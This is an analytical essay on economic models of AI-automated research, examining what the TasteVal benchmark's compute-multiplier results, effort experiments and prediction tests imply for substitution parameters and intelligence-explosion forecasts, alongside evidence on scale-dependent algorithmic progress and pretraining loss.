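Early experiments in a research run bring larger gains than later ones, which probably explains much of the difference between the two trends. GPT-5.2 got about 70% of the way to the experts' final scores, a point the experts had reached with only about 28% of their compute. Near the experts' final scores, even a slightly higher score corresponds to much more compute. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the multiplier rose about ninefold while scores tripled. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, it rose eightfold while scores rose only 1.6-fold. Steady improvement in scores can therefore look like a sudden acceleration in compute savings once models approach the experts' level.

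Compute savings are still the right measure for a forecaster who wants to know B, but the three-month doubling time describes experiments that researchers run until returns are small. The doubling time lengthened when Jaffe and Sherburn cut all runs short, although it stayed within the original interval for budgets of 10 hours or more.

### Is a better model a rise in B?

If a lab replaces Opus 4.8 with Opus 5.5 and gets the same results with 37% of the compute, B appears to have risen 2.7-fold, but two features of the benchmark complicate this reading.

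First, the compute is serial. Each attempt runs one experiment at a time on one chip, so a multiplier of 2 means the work takes half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean the researcher could finish in the original time with half the hardware. A longer run allows more rounds of learning, whereas extra chips only allow more experiments per round. A run that reaches its goal sooner may also save coding work, in which case the gain is closer to neutral progress, T.

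The other complication is that the budget doesn't limit thinking. An Opus 5.5 run costs $282 on average, including the chip, while an expert's run costs $9,123, mostly in salary. Because AI labor is cheap, Opus 5.5 could have supplied a lot of it even at that low price. It may have saved compute by thinking more about each experiment than a person could afford to.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of more thinking by running Opus 5.0 at several levels of effort. Its multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. They then built a version that had to produce 200,000 tokens before it could idle during an experiment. On the six tasks used for this comparison, the extra thinking made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary maximum setting and raised total cost by 53%. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no real effect.

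The model's behavior changed in ways that would plausibly save compute. It wrote down numerical predictions before its experiments finished, set conditions for abandoning an experiment, and canceled 3.4 experiments per run, up from 1.25. This was a movement along an isoquant, because the same model did more work on each experiment and nobody had discovered a better research method.

With the extra thinking, Opus 5.0 was statistically indistinguishable from Opus 5.5, though it cost 42% more. If an older model can always match a newer one by thinking longer, the newer model has only made labor more productive and hasn't raised the speedup ceiling. The newer model raises B only if it still saves compute when the older one has unlimited thinking time. TasteVal doesn't establish where the gains from longer thinking stop, so its multiplier could include both more productive labor and a higher B.

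### Why the effort experiment does not give σ

Extra thinking replaced some compute, but a single trade of labor for compute doesn't determine σ. It gives only the average slope of the isoquant between two points, while σ depends on how the slope changes.

For a rough illustration, treat the 53% higher cost as 53% more labor. The lab then gets the same result from L = 1.53 and K = 0.72 as from L = K = 1. A CES curve with ρ = −0.4 passes through both points if γ is 0.53. So does one with ρ = 0.5 if γ is 0.61. The first curve implies a ceiling of 4.8 and the second implies none. (The actual increase in thinking must have been larger than 53%, because the total also includes the chip and the coding agent, but the same problem would arise with any figure.)

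Three or more points on one isoquant would be enough to begin estimating σ. Opus 5.0 ran at four settings, but the published multipliers compare each run with a reference at the score reached by the weaker of the two, so the points lie on different isoquants. Someone with the raw data could fix one score on each task and record the thinking and chip time each setting needed to reach it. Given the wide intervals, this would take many more runs.

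### Predicting experiments instead of running them

A researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out can skip it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four tasks. For each experiment, the models saw its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run.

The error is measured against the typical change from one experiment to the next. Using the last score as the forecast gives an error of 0.61. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and found that the same experiment gives slightly different results each time, so even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models have an error near 0.41, about halfway between the two.

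Forecasts this accurate might let a lab discard ideas that look much worse than its current best. They are less useful for choosing between two promising ideas, which may differ by less than the error. The error is also falling slowly, by about 0.05 a year, and on the current trend models would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030.

The prediction test provides even less evidence about σ than the effort experiment does, because it doesn't measure how many experiments a lab could skip or vary how long the models think.

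### What TasteVal does to two forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into two existing models and call the outcomes naive extrapolations. Both models depend on how research improves with general capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index (interval 3.1 to 8.8).

Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters for the AI Futures Model imply that research taste doubles about every 8 points. If it doubles every 4.6 points instead, the probability of a "taste-only singularity" rises from 51% to 88%. In that scenario, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. The median date for artificial superintelligence also moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

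This calculation assumes that the recent trend continues, that it holds in frontier research, and that skills the benchmark leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. It also treats a saving in compute as a gain in T, which multiplies all research effort, although compute enters the model with an exponent of only 0.65. This is valid only if better researchers save labor in the same proportion as compute. If TasteVal measures savings in compute alone, taste in the model's sense would double at best every 4.6/0.65 = 7.1 points. That is close to Kokotajlo's original 8, so most of the revision would disappear.

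The second forecast uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress sustains itself if each index point raises research effort by about 15%. TasteVal adds an effect that their calibration lacked: effective experiment compute doubles every 4.6 points, or grows by about 15% per point. Jaffe and Sherburn find that, with this effect included, progress would sustain itself if the return to researcher quality is above about 0.21. This parameter describes how much more work a smarter AI gets from the same inference compute, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 0.15 to 0.3.

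This second result assumes that the lab is fully automated and that the gains from better taste don't overlap with those Cunningham and colleagues already count. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the condition holds only in the upper half of their range, and it fails across the whole range once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

The same numbers give a rough value for ψ, the exponent that links savings on experiments to improvements in software (B = A^ψ). Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. TasteVal's multiplier doubles every 4.6 points, so ψ is about 4.5/4.6, or 0.98, with a range from 0.51 to 1.45. Before December 2025, the multiplier doubled every 15.7 points, and at that pace ψ would be 0.29.

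With σ below 1, an explosion required ψ above 0.79 or 0.53, depending on the estimate of returns. ψ is above both thresholds on the recent trend and below both on the older one. This estimate of ψ is fragile because it attributes the whole multiplier to B, including whatever longer thinking contributed, and assumes that a point gained through better software improves taste as much as a point gained through a larger training run.

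The trend may also slow. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no new components, only known methods that the models had tuned, combined or modified. The experts' submissions had no new components either, so this isn't evidence that models are worse than people at inventing methods in 40 hours. But it means TasteVal has not yet tested whether compute savings can keep growing once they depend on new ideas.

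### Do the savings carry over to larger runs?

TasteVal's experiments are tiny by the standards of frontier labs. According to Epoch AI, Meta's final training run for Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, about 770,000 times the budget of one TasteVal attempt. The best models' multipliers changed little when that budget changed. Opus 5.5's multiplier, for example, stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every budget from 10 to 40 hours. But a fourfold range is far too narrow to support extrapolating to frontier scale.

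The tasks are also unusually tidy, since researchers get a quick and reliable score for each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts did not attempt the harder version. The result still suggests that compute savings depend on knowing what to optimize, which is often the hard part of frontier research.

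Better algorithms are a separate source of savings, which TasteVal mostly excludes because models and experts can use the same published methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that these savings depend heavily on the size of the run. They write the saving as f(C), where a new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. In the notation used here, B would differ for each size of experiment.

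An earlier study estimated that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Everything they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain at small scale. They estimated that the total gain at that scale, including innovations they didn't test, was less than 100-fold.

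Most of the rest came from switching from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and from balancing model size and training data better. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. Together they account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct at 2023 scale, measured in logarithms. The transformers they trained had at most 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figure is a long extrapolation.

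Their experiments also show that savings can overlap. Multiplying the separate gains from each feature predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but using all the features together gave a 7.9-fold improvement. A forecaster who multiplied published savings to estimate B would overstate it.

Small runs can mislead researchers, as they did about the balance between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule for this balance from relatively small models. A 2022 study found that the amount of data should grow much faster than their rule implied. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but diverge at larger ones. By 2023, following the old rule would have required 3.7 times as much compute as following the new one. The faulty extrapolation didn't stop progress, and researchers corrected it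 within two years.

If compute savings had been the full 22,000-fold for AI labor but only 100-fold for experiments, ψ from better algorithms alone would be 0.46. This value is probably too low for a leading lab, whose experiments are far larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues.

Other measurements suggest large savings even for modest models. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the compute needed to reach modest capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over its sample period. It attributes most progress at the frontier to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, and credits algorithmic advances that developers shared with only a 7.5-fold gain.

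These figures are hard to compare with those of Gundlach and colleagues because the baselines differ. A gain over GPT-2's original training recipe includes the effect of fixing that recipe's flaws, and the 8,000-fold figure also includes techniques specific to one developer or model. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the same series of models can show rapid progress against one baseline and none against another. When estimating B for a lab, the relevant baseline is whatever its own experiments used last year.

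### The dispute over mid-sized experiments

In a guest post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson argues that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to discover and confirm. His team tested several advances on a model with 165 million parameters. Three that help at every scale together reduced the compute needed 3.5-fold, compared with the 10- to 50-fold reduction he attributes to the transformer in large models. A lab could miss a useful idea by testing it on models that are too small. When multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models. Memory was not a serious constraint for those models, so the method's value became clear only as models grew.

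Josephson partly accepts Davidson's objection that labs can extrapolate from small runs. He suspects that labs learn enough from experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s without constantly doing frontier runs. But he points out that these experiments are small only compared with today's largest runs, and would have been enormous a few years ago.

His reply fits Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier formula, B = x/K_tra, with a large and fairly steady x. On fixed hardware, the largest runs would stop growing, so B would stop falling.

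Scale dependence also inflates estimates of the returns to research effort, r, because gains from larger training runs are counted as software progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small. He guesses that companies compare their new algorithms with ones recent enough that compute has grown only a few-fold since.

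In Davidson's invented example, a company trains its 2026 model with three times the compute of its 2025 model, and finds that the old algorithms would have needed 3.3 times the 2026 model's compute to match it. At the 2025 scale, the gain from the new algorithms would have been only 2.5-fold. Using the smaller gain lowers r by about a quarter. If experiments gain as much as AI labor, an estimate of 1.89 would drop to 1.44, still enough for an explosion, but an estimate of 1.26 would drop to 0.96, which is too low for one. So even a correction that Davidson calls small could decide whether the model predicts an explosion. He asks companies to rerun each year's algorithms at the previous year's scale and publish the results.

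### What falling pretraining loss can show

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed them for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, seven times as fast.

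Their fitted trend relates loss only to release dates, so it doesn't separate better software from larger training runs. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require research to have accelerated. In this explanation, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released a model around March 2026 that combined the research accumulated in that time. It could catch up quickly by using compute it had not yet put into pretraining. gw treats this as the default hypothesis but doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

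Loss also misses part of what software does, because it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Kaplan (2026) notes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own curve. Even perfectly separating the contributions of software and compute would give the growth of A but not B, because a finished model's loss doesn't show how much compute went into the experiments behind it. Davidson's proposed reruns would separate the two contributions, but measuring the growth of B would still require a record of experiment compute.

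Evidence on research speed is slightly more informative about bottlenecks. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) judges that AI labor has already made progress about twice as fast without hitting a compute bottleneck. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks but not milder ones. If γ = 0.5 and B is constant, a doubling of speed rules out ρ ≤ −1, because the speedup from added labor would stay below 2. At ρ = −0.4, a doubling takes only about five times the labor. If B also rose over the same period, even ρ = −1 would be consistent with a doubling.
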